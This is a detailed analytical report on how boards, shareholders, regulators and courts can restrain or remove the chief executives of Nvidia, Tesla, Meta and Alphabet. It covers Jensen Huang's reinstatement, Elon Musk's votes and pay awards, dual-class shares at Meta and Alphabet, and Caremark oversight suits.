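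The campaign continued on Friday 20 November, when Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in technology except the board thought the board had made a huge mistake. On Sunday Trump posted that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang, which he thought would be best for the company and the country, as Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

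On Monday 23 November Nvidia announced that its directors had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang in all three roles. The directors said that a series of meetings with him had satisfied them about his candour and ability to lead, and that input from senior US government officials had left them confident that his return posed no national security risk. Trump said he had "convinced" the board (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Kress went back to being only the chief financial officer (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*).

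### The share price

Nvidia's shares rose 29% before the market opened on 23 November and were up about 34% at midday. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 5%. Nvidia was worth about $3.8 trillion on 17 November. Even if its shares had fallen by a fifth before the rise, a 34% gain would have added about $1 trillion.

The fall in Nvidia's share price after Huang's resignation is harder to measure. Nolan describes a sharp sell-off in the week before Huang returned, which spread to other AI companies. By 17 November Nvidia's shares had lost about 17% since the start of the year. Altimeter's and Atreides's disclosures imply a price of about $200 at the end of June, and the company's value on 17 November implies about $156, or 22% less. But the scandal began before the resignation, and investors were also worried about AI spending after the Democrats won the midterm elections.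 The shares rose 4.5% in late trading on 17 November, after Jones ruled out Huang's return and Nvidia published its forecast.

The jump on 23 November is better evidence because it followed a single announcement. Taken at face value, it means investors thought Nvidia was worth about a quarter less without Huang. But some of the gain probably had less to do with his skill as a manager. Investors had feared that Nvidia would stop financing its customers and other AI companies if he left, and his return ended weeks of uncertainty. It also showed that Nvidia had the president's goodwill, which matters because the company needs government licences to export some of its products.

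### Why shareholders did not vote

Shareholders did not vote on Huang's departure or his return. The directors could restore his board seat themselves, because Delaware law normally lets them fill a vacancy.

No shareholder vote was threatened, but the press discussed whether Huang might nominate directors. Nvidia lets a shareholder, or a group of up to 20, put candidates in its own voting materials if they have held at least 3% of the voting power for three years. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that Huang appeared to meet that requirement. But on a board of ten or eleven he could have nominated only two people this way, and they would have had to be independent, which would probably have excluded Huang himself. Nvidia would not accept nominations until 24 February 2027, and as of 19 November its filings showed no sign that he had made any.

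Two allies could not have outvoted the other directors. A wealthy investor, or Huang himself, could instead have paid for a campaign to replace the entire board at the 2027 annual meeting. The directors could see this risk even if nobody announced such a plan. They would face re-election in about seven months, and judging by the share price, many of the voters wanted Huang back. Because each share carried one vote, Huang could not protect himself with his own votes, but the directors had to answer to investors who did not want to lose him.

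### What the board kept in place

The directors kept two of the measures they had taken while Huang was away, the investigation and a new board committee, and added a compliance post.

| Measure | Who leads it | Status after Huang's return |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang | A committee of independent directors, with outside lawyers | Continues to its conclusion, and Huang has promised to cooperate |
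| National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee | Suzanne Nora Johnson, with Stephen Neal and John Dabiri | Continues, and is hiring its own lawyers and advisers |
| Chief compliance officer | Nobody yet | The company is searching for a candidate |
| Chair of the board | Harvey Jones | Remains in the post |

Nvidia created the national security committee on 17 November, the day Jones ruled out Huang's return. It meets at least four times a year, partly without management. The company's national security and trade compliance teams report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on daily operations. The chief executive was Kress when the committee began and is presumably now Huang. The new compliance officer will report to another board committee, which should make it harder for Huang to suppress bad news.

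These measures restrain a chief executive without removing him, but the powers they grant are modest. Nvidia described the committee's task as oversight and did not mention a power to block a sale, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can stop the release of a model. The directors investigating the chief executive have also already said that they have every confidence in him.

### The Senate hearing and a lawsuit

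Huang testified to the Senate on 3 December. He apologised for falling short of company standards and said he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, PBS News reported. He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), and lawmakers signalled that their own investigation would continue. The Securities and Exchange Commission has opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, Nolan reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

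The directors also came under scrutiny a day after the vote, as Huamani and Chan described in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*. By 1 December, the news site Semafor had reported that Nvidia might add or replace directors.

In December a shareholder sued the board for reinstating Huang. The suit alleges that he hid an intimate relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's chips, according to *Nvidia Shareholder Sues Board Over Jensen Huang's CEO Return* (Reporteri, 2026). *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Jensen Huang's Return* (Pritchard, 2026) explains that under Delaware law, a shareholder who brings a derivative suit like this one must usually ask the board to pursue the claim first, or show that at least half of the directors could not consider such a request impartially. Because courts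 presume that directors act in good faith, the suit will probably struggle unless the shareholder can also show that the directors acted for improper reasons.

### Did the board correct a mistake or give way?

The directors say they learned more and changed their minds, and several facts support this. They had accepted the resignation three days after opening an investigation, much too soon for the lawyers to have established what happened. They then met Huang several times and heard from senior officials. The Justice Department's later statement fits what they say the government told them. Directors who were simply giving in might have dropped the investigation or left out the new compliance officer.

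But the government's assurance did not resolve Jones's objection of 17 November that Huang had left because of conduct inconsistent with company standards. Officials could not settle whether that conduct was acceptable in a chief executive. On national security, the assurance mostly confirmed what the directors already thought, since the board had said on 8 November that it had no reason to believe anything had been compromised. The government's endorsement was political as well as factual, because the president had publicly asked for Huang's return the day before. The board did not say which officials it had heard from, or whether the FBI had finished its inquiry.

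The other explanation is that the directors were legally free to keep Huang out but could not accept the consequences. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, said that the board "knew it had no choice but to bring him back". However, the company was operating normally, and the directors had already refused to reinstate him after the investors' letter and the petition. If pressure changed their minds, it was probably the pressure that grew after 17 November, when the shares sold off and the president intervened. The directors also had a strong reason to stay on good terms with the US government, which had just tightened the licensing rules for chip shipments to Southeast Asia.

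It is hard to tell whether the board reversed itself because of new information or because of the consequences of keeping Huang out, since the government was a source of both information and pressure. Trump's claim that he convinced the board is weak evidence because he had an interest in taking credit. The meetings with Huang had probably begun before Trump's Sunday post, though officials may have spoken to the directors privately before then. The consequences of keeping Huang out seem to explain more of the reversal than new information does, because the directors never said what had changed about the conduct for which he left. The main reason to doubt this is their statement that they were satisfied with his candour. If they had pushed him out because they thought he was hiding something, the meetings could have resolved that concern.

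If the lawyers find serious misconduct that Huang did not disclose, the investigation could force the directors to decide again whether to keep him. His 3.6% of the votes would not prevent his removal. But investors added around a trillion dollars to Nvidia's value when he returned, and the directors would have to expect much of that gain to disappear if they dismissed him.

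## Tesla: strong influence without super-voting shares

Tesla makes electric cars and develops humanoid robots and AI to drive its cars. Like Nvidia, it gives every share one vote. But Elon Musk, its chief executive since 2008, has about a fifth of the votes, compared with Jensen Huang's 3.6% at Nvidia. No other Tesla shareholder has nearly as many. Since 2018, shareholders have agreed every time the board has asked them to pay Musk or keep him.

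### Musk's stake and votes

Tesla's April 2026 *Form 10-K/A*, an amendment to its annual report, attributes 717 million shares, or 20.3%, to Musk at the end of 2025. That figure included 304 million shares he had the right to buy under a 2018 pay award. According to an August 2026 article on Webull, he has since acquired those shares and can already vote them, although they will not fully vest until January 2028. Until then, he might still forfeit shares by leaving.

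Tesla has also issued 424 million shares to Musk under a 2025 award, but he has yet to earn them. Until he does, Tesla's corporate secretary votes them in the same proportions as all the other shares, including Musk's. His 717 million shares are about 18% of the total, but 20.3% of the shares whose holders decide how to vote them. His economic stake is about the same size.

### How a fifth of the votes can be enough

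Many Tesla shareholders other than Musk do not vote. At the November 2025 annual meeting, shareholders voted 73.6% of all shares. If Musk voted all of his shares, other holders voted about 69% of theirs. If they voted at the same rate today, he would now cast about 27% of the votes and need less than a third of the rest for a majority.

Few other holders are large enough to organise such a majority. The fund managers Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together held about 17% of Tesla in October 2025, according to the *Proxy Paper* (2025) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that advises institutional investors on how to vote. Tesla also has an unusually large following among retail investors, people who buy shares for themselves, and many of them admire Musk.

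Tesla has made it easier to collect retail investors' votes. In September 2026 the SEC cleared a programme that lets these investors sign a standing instruction to vote with the board, according to *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (Lambert, 2026). They cannot sign one to vote against it. Participants can leave out mergers and contested elections, override the instruction on any proposal, or cancel it. Unless they act, Tesla counts their votes for the board as soon as it files its proxy statement, before they have received the statement. ExxonMobil already had a similar programme.

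The directors' ties to Musk also help him. One director is his brother, Kimbal. Another, Ira Ehrenpreis, chairs the committees on pay and governance and joined the board of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, in February 2026. A third, JB Straubel, runs a battery recycler that trades with Tesla. Tesla considers seven of its nine directors independent, including Ehrenpreis and Straubel, while Glass Lewis counted five.

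Tesla's rules make it slow to replace these directors. The board is staggered, so a challenger could not win a majority of its seats before 2028, and Musk's seat is not up for election until 2029. Shareholders need half of the voting power to call a special meeting, and they can act by written consent only if they all agree.

Changing Tesla's main governance rules requires the support of two-thirds of all shares, so shares that aren't voted count against the change. At normal turnout, Musk can block such a change alone, because even if every other voter and all 424 million unearned shares supported it, they would make up only about 60% of the total.

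In November 2025 Tesla's board asked shareholders to vote on abolishing the supermajority rules but made no recommendation. *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* (Lambert, 2026) reports that holders of 39.4% of all shares supported the proposal. That was slightly more than half of the shares voted, but far too few to pass. Earlier proposals had also won majorities without reaching the threshold (Electrek, 2025). Shareholders at the same meeting backed annual elections for every director, according to Outlook Business' *Tesla Shareholders Approve Elon Musk’s Record $1 Tn Pay Package*. In 2026 the board said it would not bring back proposals for either change.

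### The 2018 securities settlement

In 2018, when Musk was both chair and chief executive, a shareholder proposed that Tesla require an independent chair. The proposal failed at the annual meeting in June by roughly 86 million votes to 17 million. Musk held about 34 million shares, so around three-quarters of the other votes were also against it.

In August 2018 Musk tweeted that he had secured the funding to take Tesla private at $420 a share. The SEC sued him on 27 September for misleading investors and asked a court to bar him from serving as an officer or director of any listed company. Tesla's shares fell about 14% the next day. He settled on 29 September without admitting or denying the allegations. Musk agreed to step down as chairman for at least three years but stayed on as chief executive and as a director. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and Tesla agreed to add two independent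 directors and to supervise what he published about the company. The shares rose about 17% on the next trading day.

The regulator had imposed the change that shareholders had rejected three months earlier. Musk could deter shareholders by threatening to leave Tesla, but not the regulator, which was asking a court to make him leave. The share price suggests that investors were far more worried about losing him than about who chaired the board.

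Robyn Denholm, a director since 2014, became chair that November and still holds the post. The change restrained Musk less than its supporters might have hoped. In 2019 the SEC went back to court, arguing that he had tweeted about Tesla's production without the approval the settlement required. The two sides then agreed on more specific rules. Lambert writes that Denholm's critics have long accused her of letting Musk do as he likes.

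### The 2018 pay award in court

Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for Musk in March 2018. The award, worth up to $55.8 billion, gave him options to buy shares at a fixed price if the company met targets for growth in its market value and business. Tesla later met all of the targets.

Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued Musk and the directors over the award in June 2018. The case went to trial in Delaware in November 2022, and in January 2024 the judge, Kathaleen McCormick, ordered Tesla to cancel the award. She found that Musk had controlled Tesla in the negotiations over it, although he owned only about 22% of the shares. She based this finding on his power as a celebrated founder and chief executive, and on his personal and financial ties to the directors who were supposed to bargain with him. She also found that Tesla had not told shareholders enough about those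 ties for their approval to count as fully informed. The defendants therefore had to prove that the award was fair, and they failed.

Tesla responded by asking shareholders to vote again. SOC Investment Group's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024) urged them to reject both the award and the re-election of Kimbal Musk and James Murdoch, the two directors standing that year. Tesla (2024) announced that shareholders had approved the award in June 2024 and voted to move the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas. About 72% of the votes favoured the award, excluding the Musk brothers' shares. Kimbal Musk and Murdoch were both re-elected, the less popular with 67.9% of the vote.

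The second vote is better evidence of what shareholders wanted than the first, because the trial had publicised the directors' ties to Musk. But in December 2024 McCormick held that shareholders could not reverse a judgment by voting after the trial, and she awarded Tornetta's lawyers $345 million.

The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay award in December 2025. It held that cancelling the whole award was the wrong remedy because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work, and it granted $1 in nominal damages instead. The justices said they disagreed about whether the defendants had done wrong, so they did not decide whether Musk had controlled Tesla with 22% of the shares. Musk later forfeited 96 million shares that Tesla had given him in case he lost the appeal.

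An investor with nine shares could no longer bring such a case, because Tesla used Texas law to require a 3% stake to file a derivative suit. In November 2025 shareholders voted down proposals to limit Tesla's use of such laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws* (2025).

### A quarter of the votes and the 2025 award

In January 2024, two weeks before McCormick's first ruling, Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, and that otherwise he would prefer to build products outside Tesla. Carlist's *Elon Musk Seeks 25% Voting Control of Tesla* quotes him as wanting enough votes to be "influential" but still able to be "overturned". He repeated the point to investors in October 2025, saying that he wanted strong influence over the robots Tesla was building, but not so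 many votes that nobody could fire him if he went insane.

In these statements, Musk accepts that shareholders should be able to remove a chief executive who becomes dangerous. He has not accepted this limit at SpaceX, where his Class B shares protect him from removal. The statements also contain a threat, which was credible because Musk already had his own AI company, xAI.

The board responded with a new award for Musk of 423.7 million shares, worth up to about $1 trillion. Meridian Compensation Partners (2025) describes how a special committee of directors first concluded that keeping Musk was in Tesla's best interests and then that a very large award was the best way to do it. The shares are divided into twelve equal blocks. To earn each block, Musk must meet both a target for Tesla's market value and a business target. The market value targets rise from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion, which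 is more than six times Tesla's value at the end of 2024. The business targets include a million robots, a million self-driving taxis and adjusted annual earnings of up to $400 billion. To earn the last two blocks, Musk must also help plan his succession.

Each block of shares would add to Musk's votes as well as his wealth. The table assumes that Tesla issues no more shares, that Musk sells none, and that other holders vote 69% of theirs.

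| Stage | Musk's voting power | Share of other votes needed to outvote him |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 15.3% | 63% |
| After the court restored the 2018 award | 20.3% | 68% |
| If he earns half of the 2025 award | 24.8% | 74% |
| If he earns all of it | 28.8% | 79% |

If Musk had the 25% voting control he asked for, shareholders could still outvote him, but they would need about three-quarters of the other votes. No recent vote at Tesla has come near that level of opposition.

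Denholm campaigned for the award in October 2025. In a letter that Tesla (2025) filed with the SEC, she presented the vote as a decision on whether to keep Musk. In a newspaper interview that Tesla also filed, she said, "He gets nothing if he doesn't perform against the goals". The same article quoted New Mexico's state treasurer, Laura Montoya, who called it unconscionable to offer so much to a chief executive who had already badly damaged the company.

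Glass Lewis recommended voting against Musk's pay award because it would dilute other shareholders too much. Institutional Shareholder Services, the other leading proxy adviser, also opposed it, as did Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Officials responsible for public money in New York City, Maryland, Colorado, Nevada and New Mexico signed a letter against it, according to Manifest. The Florida SBA, which manages the state's pension money, strongly supported the award because Musk's pay would depend entirely on performance.

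Tesla shareholders approved Elon Musk's pay award on 6 November 2025, with more than 75% of the votes cast in favour. Texas law let Musk vote his own shares. Assuming he voted all of them for the award, about 68% of the other votes were also in favour, so it would have passed without his votes.

### xAI and the proposed merger with SpaceX

At the same meeting, an advisory shareholder proposal asked the board to authorise an investment in xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025) reported 1.06 billion votes for it, 916 million against and 473 million abstentions. Tesla's bylaws treat abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed. Musk held roughly 509 million shares. If he voted them for the investment, the other shareholders opposed it by a wide margin, but if he did not vote, slightly more of them favoured it than opposed it.

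The board went ahead anyway, and in January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI. When SpaceX bought xAI in February, the investment became SpaceX shares. xAI had already bought about $430 million of Tesla's products in 2025, mostly large batteries. Tesla's audit committee must approve such deals, and shareholders had no binding vote on the investment.

In October 2026 the boards of Tesla and SpaceX each formed a committee to consider merging the two companies (Dow, 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*). Denholm leads Tesla's committee. Musk said he had recused himself from the talks, but SpaceX said any deal would need his approval (Li, 2026, *特斯拉股东支持马斯克薪酬，董事会主席获连任、称不能保证与SpaceX达成合并*, in Chinese). A merger could also give Musk much of his 2025 award early, because if Tesla were sold, the sale price could satisfy the award's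 terms even if the company had not met its business targets, as Lambert explains.

Tesla's shareholders had a chance to object at the annual meeting on 3 December 2026, but they re-elected Musk, Denholm and Straubel for three years and, in an advisory vote, approved Musk's 2025 pay, valued at $158 billion on paper. The ballot contained no shareholder proposals and nothing on the merger.

The merger itself would need at least 1.98 billion votes, more than half of all Tesla's shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Musk's own shares would supply over a third of those votes unless the companies agreed to exclude them. But low turnout would work against him here, because every unvoted share counts as a vote against the deal.

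### Why shareholders kept backing Musk

Many shareholders had good reason to be satisfied. According to Glass Lewis, Tesla returned an average of about 71% a year over the five years to the end of 2024, compared with 14.5% for the S&P 500. But its three-year average was worse than the index's. Investors who disliked Musk could also sell, so those still voting in 2025 were probably more loyal to him than the typical investor who had bought the shares over the years.

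Shareholders' fear that Musk would leave also mattered, and Tesla encouraged it. The board called the 2025 award a way to keep him, and Morningstar's *Tesla* judged that it would probably keep most of his time on the company. This fear is hard to separate from satisfaction with Musk, because investors fear losing a chief executive only if they think the company is worth more with him. But satisfied shareholders support the board on most things, whereas fearful ones support it when Musk might leave and feel freer to disagree when he probably won't.

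The November 2025 results fit somewhat better with the explanation that shareholders feared losing Musk. Shareholders approved his pay award by three to one, but more than half of the votes went against the board's wishes on annual elections, and slightly more than half were for abolishing the supermajority rules that protect the board. Shareholders also supported the xAI investment much less strongly than the award. Many seem to have wanted a more accountable board as long as they could keep Musk.

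The third possibility, that shareholders had no real choice, is only partly right. They could have rejected both pay awards, and the 2025 result did not depend on Musk's votes. But they have never been able to vote for a rival group of directors who had another chief executive in mind. In 2026 they could oppose the three nominees, who ran unopposed. When shareholders asked for rules that would make such a contest easier, a majority vote was not enough to pass them.

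None of these votes was about whether Musk's conduct was dangerous to the public, so they are weak evidence of how shareholders would respond if it were. Five of the nine directors could still vote to dismiss him, and he could not use his shares to stop them. But he could then concentrate on SpaceX, which already owns xAI, and Tesla's shareholders would bear the cost.

The merger might end Tesla shareholders' ability to outvote Musk. Under the plan the companies are discussing, shareholders would exchange their Tesla shares for shares in SpaceX, where Musk has a majority of the votes. Unless he gave up that control as part of the deal, the merger vote would be their last chance to outvote him.

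## Meta and Alphabet: founders who can outvote everyone else

Mark Zuckerberg, who co-founded Meta as Facebook in 2004 and is its chair and chief executive, owns about 13.5% of the company but has 60.8% of the votes. Meta's other shareholders could not outvote him even if all of them turned against him, whereas Tesla's shareholders could outvote Elon Musk if enough of them did. At Alphabet, the parent company of Google, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have 52.7% of the votes.

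Both companies develop advanced AI models. Zuckerberg runs Meta himself, while Page and Brin sit on Alphabet's board and leave management to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who has hardly any shareholder votes.

### Share classes

| | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | One vote per share | One vote per share |
| Class B | Ten votes per share | Ten votes per share |
| Class C | None | No votes |
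| Founders' economic stake, 2026 | About 13.5% | Less than 11% |
| Founders' voting power, 2026 | 60.8% | 52.7% |
| Chief executive | Mark Zuckerberg | Sundar Pichai |
| Chair of the board | Mark Zuckerberg | John Hennessy |

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 2.2 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares. Zuckerberg controls 99.8% of the Class B shares, which generally become Class A shares when sold. He needs 9.1% of the company to outvote everyone else, and he could sell nearly a third of his holding before falling below that.

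All of Meta's directors now stand for election every year. If Zuckerberg sold enough stock that Class B shares carried less than half of the votes, the board would automatically become staggered, and only the directors could fill vacancies. Other shareholders could then outvote him, but they could no longer replace most of the board at a single annual meeting.

Alphabet protects its founders' voting majority by issuing Class C shares, which carry no votes. Google first issued them in 2014, after settling a lawsuit by shareholders who objected. Alphabet has 5.4 billion of them, about 45% of all its shares, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). The company pays employees in Class C shares, so paying them does not dilute the founders' voting power. The board asked shareholders for another 200 million in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). If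 every Class C share carried one vote, the founders' Class B shares would have about 38% of the votes. The estimate of the founders' economic stake comes from *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal published by the investor network PRI.

### Dismissing Zuckerberg or Pichai

Meta's board has the legal power to dismiss Zuckerberg. Although Meta is a controlled company, it considers every director except Zuckerberg independent, and seven of the twelve directors could dismiss him at a full meeting. He could then remove those seven by signing a written consent, and the directors he chose to replace them could reinstate him. Unless a court intervened, he would need only his own votes to return, whereas Sam Altman's return to OpenAI depended on a staff revolt and an offer from Microsoft.

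Alphabet's directors could dismiss Pichai, and he lacks the votes to reverse the decision. But they would need Page and Brin to at least tolerate it, because the two founders together could replace them. Neither founder has a majority alone, so other shareholders could decide the matter if the two disagreed.

Pichai is therefore much easier to remove than Zuckerberg, but this protects the public only if Page and Brin are more careful than he is. They could also replace a chief executive they considered too cautious about AI. If they wanted Alphabet to do something dangerous, the other shareholders could not outvote them.

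### Estimating what independent shareholders want

Meta publishes one total for each vote, without a breakdown by share class. Investors can still estimate how independent shareholders voted by subtracting Zuckerberg's votes. The example below uses the counts in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) for a May 2026 proposal for Meta to move to one vote per share.

1. Start with the published result. Shareholders cast 1,312.7 million votes for the proposal and 3,647.7 million against, so about 26% were in favour.
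2. Count Zuckerberg's votes. His 341.8 million Class B shares carry ten votes each, and he also votes 0.6 million Class A shares, which makes 3,418.9 million votes.
3. Work out how he voted. The votes in favour and the abstentions together came to only 1,321 million, so at least 2,098 million of his votes must have been against. He had no obvious reason to split them, so assume that all of them were.
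4. Subtract his votes from the total against: 3,647.7 million − 3,418.9 million = 228.8 million.
5. Recalculate the support: 1,312.7 / (1,312.7 + 228.8) = 85.2%.

The governance newsletter post *Meta AGM Results* gives the same figure. About 30% of the independent votes were not cast for or against the proposal. Even if all of them had been cast against it, about 60% of independent votes would have been in favour.

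The assumption in the third step gives the highest possible estimate of independent support, because any votes Zuckerberg cast in favour would have to be subtracted from the "for" column instead. NorthStar Asset Management's *Shareholder Rebuttal to Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Opposition Statement* (2026) claims that 88% of outside shareholders supported equal voting in 2025. Illinois State Treasurer Michael Frerichs (2026), who invests in Meta on behalf of a college savings trust, estimated 82.4%. The published counts allow at most about 82.5% among Class A shares, so NorthStar's figure is too high.

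### Votes on equal voting, child safety and AI

NorthStar has proposed equal voting at Meta for twelve years in a row. The table compares the results with those of several proposals on child safety and AI, using Meta's *Form 8-K* (2022) and the equivalent filings for 2023, 2025 and 2026. The estimates leave out all Class B votes, nearly all of which now belong to Zuckerberg. Like the estimate above, they are upper limits.

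| Proposal | Year | Support, all votes | Estimated support, Class A votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 2022 | 28% | 92% |
| One vote per share | 2023 | 28% | 92% |
| One vote per share | 2025 | 26% | 82% |
| One vote per share | 2026 | 26% | 85% |
| Child sexual exploitation online | 2022 | 17% | 57% |
| Report on child safety | 2023 | 16% | 54% |
| Report on child safety | 2025 | 13% | 43% |
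| Report on linking executive pay to child safety | 2026 | 3% | 11% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 2025 | 10% | 32% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 2026 | 10% | 33% |

Frerichs estimated that in 2024, 83.8% of the votes cast by Meta's independent shareholders supported equal voting, 59.0% supported a child safety report and 53.4% supported a report on misinformation from generative AI. Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META* reports that the proxy adviser Institutional Shareholder Services had recommended the AI proposal. Open MIC's *Nearly Half of Independent Facebook Shareholders Buck Company Recommendations* put independent support for equal voting at 83% in 2018. Support appears even stronger among Alphabet's independent shareholders. An equal-voting proposal there won about 31% of all votes in June 2026, and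 an estimated 96% without the insiders' votes.

These proposals are advisory, so Meta's board could have ignored them even if they had passed. A binding change would be harder to pass, because Delaware law gives Class B holders a separate vote on a charter amendment that takes away their class's rights. Zuckerberg could use that vote to block the change even if he lost the overall vote.

The child safety and AI results do not show independent investors consistently trying to restrain him. Majorities supported some proposals up to 2024, but the 2025 and 2026 proposals in the table would have failed even without the Class B votes. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about child safety, and a Los Angeles jury found it negligent in designing its platforms. Two months later, only 11% of Class A votes supported a report on tying executives' pay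 to child safety. Some investors may have objected to the link to pay rather than to the cause, since earlier proposals without it won much more support.

Most independent shareholders do not seem to want Zuckerberg gone. Without his own votes, he would still have won 79.4% support for re-election as a director in 2026. Together with the equal-voting result, this means at least 64% of the independent votes favoured both his re-election and equal voting. Many investors apparently want the power to remove him but do not want to use it yet. An unopposed election is a weak test, though, because voting against him offered no alternative chief executive.

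### The directors' duty of oversight

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still go to court. Directors' fiduciary duty includes a duty to oversee the company, usually called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 Delaware case. Caremark was a health care company that prosecutors had accused of paying doctors for patient referrals. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about possible law-breaking reaches them.

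Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors can breach it by failing to set up any system for reporting such problems, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it, for example by ignoring warnings.

Allen thought this might be the hardest kind of claim in corporate law for a shareholder to win. The shareholder must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, rather than mere carelessness. Almost every large company has some reporting system, so the dispute is usually about what the directors knew. Shareholders often have to work this out from board minutes before they can question anyone under oath. They must also overcome the rule, described in the Nvidia section, that normally leaves the board to decide whether the company should sue.

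Courts do let some claims proceed. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder had plausibly alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety, the company's most important risk.

This duty would be difficult to use against a reckless AI executive. It mainly concerns compliance with the law, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to lawful business risks. If directors receive regular safety reports and then let the chief executive release a dangerous but legal model, they have probably not breached it. A company can further reduce its directors' legal exposure by setting up committees. In 2025 Meta created one for audit and privacy and another for risk and strategy.

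### The privacy suit

The most important *Caremark* case against Meta's directors began in 2018, when journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. In a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, Facebook had promised to protect users' data better. In 2019 it agreed to pay a record $5 billion penalty for violating that settlement.

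Shareholders, including California's pension fund for teachers, brought a derivative suit in Delaware. They alleged that Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, had knowingly run the company in violation of the 2012 settlement, and that other directors had failed to stop them. They also alleged that the board had overpaid the agency to keep it from pursuing Zuckerberg personally, and that he had sold shares knowing the scandal was coming. The plaintiffs wanted the defendants to repay Meta more than $8 billion in penalties and legal costs. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

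The trial opened on 16 July 2025 before Kathaleen McCormick, the judge who had cancelled Musk's pay award at Tesla. The two sides settled the next day, before Zuckerberg had testified. That November they disclosed that Meta would receive $190 million, which the shareholders behind the 2026 equal-voting proposal described as the second-largest settlement of an oversight suit on record.

The payment was about 2.4% of what the plaintiffs had sought, and about 0.2% of Meta's operating profit for 2025. It went to the company because the suit was derivative, so Zuckerberg benefited slightly as an owner. He kept both his jobs and all his votes. Still, he could not vote the suit down, and it brought him and his directors within a few days of testifying about what they had known, which no shareholder vote could have done.

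An earlier suit restrained Zuckerberg more. In 2016 Facebook planned to issue non-voting shares so that he could give away most of his wealth without losing control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before he was due to testify. That case was easier to bring because he had a personal interest in the plan, and courts review such deals much more strictly than a board's oversight.

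### AI spending and the superintelligence group

In May 2025 Meta asked shareholders to approve a new plan for paying employees in shares. Unlike most of the votes described above, this one was binding. The plan passed with 75% of all votes, but only about 21% of Class A votes supported it.

The following month Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg put him in charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and personally recruited researchers for it, reportedly offering some more than $100 million. Neither the purchase nor the new group required a shareholder vote, but the share plan did. Without Zuckerberg's votes, Meta would probably have had to propose a less generous plan to investors or pay its recruits more in cash.

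Meta's shares fell 11% on 30 October 2025, after the company forecast still higher AI spending. NorthStar puts the loss in market value at $214 billion. A chief executive without voting control might have worried that investors would try to replace the board. But Amazon and Microsoft, which have one vote per share, spent on a similar scale, so a company can spend this much without a controlling founder. Zuckerberg's extra votes matter more if investors turn against the spending and he wants to continue.

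That happened with the metaverse, Zuckerberg's plan for shared virtual worlds. In May 2022 a shareholder proposal asked for a report and an advisory vote on it, and won at most 10% of Class A votes. Investors had changed their minds by October, when Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in a day. That week the investment firm Altimeter Capital published a letter asking Meta to cut staff costs by 20% and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. In November Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people, about 13% of the staff, but he did not accept the spending limit. Reality Labs, the metaverse division, lost about $19 billion in 2025 and has lost more than $80 billion since 2020, according to NorthStar, which dates Meta's pivot away from virtual reality to March 2026.

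Outside investors can influence Zuckerberg through the share price, especially since Meta pays its staff partly in shares, but he decides how much of their advice to take. They can also vote against other directors in protest. In 2023 AllianceBernstein, an investment manager, withheld its votes from Peggy Alford and Marc Andreessen because they sat on Meta's governance committee while the company kept unequal voting rights. In 2026, without Zuckerberg's votes, Alford, who chairs the committee, would have won only 56% of the vote, and John Elkann, who had missed several meetings, would have won 45%. Both stayed on the board.

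### The defence of founder control

Page made the classic defence in a letter to investors in Google's 2004 prospectus. He wrote that new shareholders would share fully in the company's economic future but have "little ability to influence its strategic decisions through their voting rights". He argued that this would protect Google from takeovers and from pressure to meet quarterly targets. He also promised that Google would do good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains". Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, would have 37.6% of the votes after the listing. Page correctly predicted that the founders' control would grow as other insiders sold their shares.

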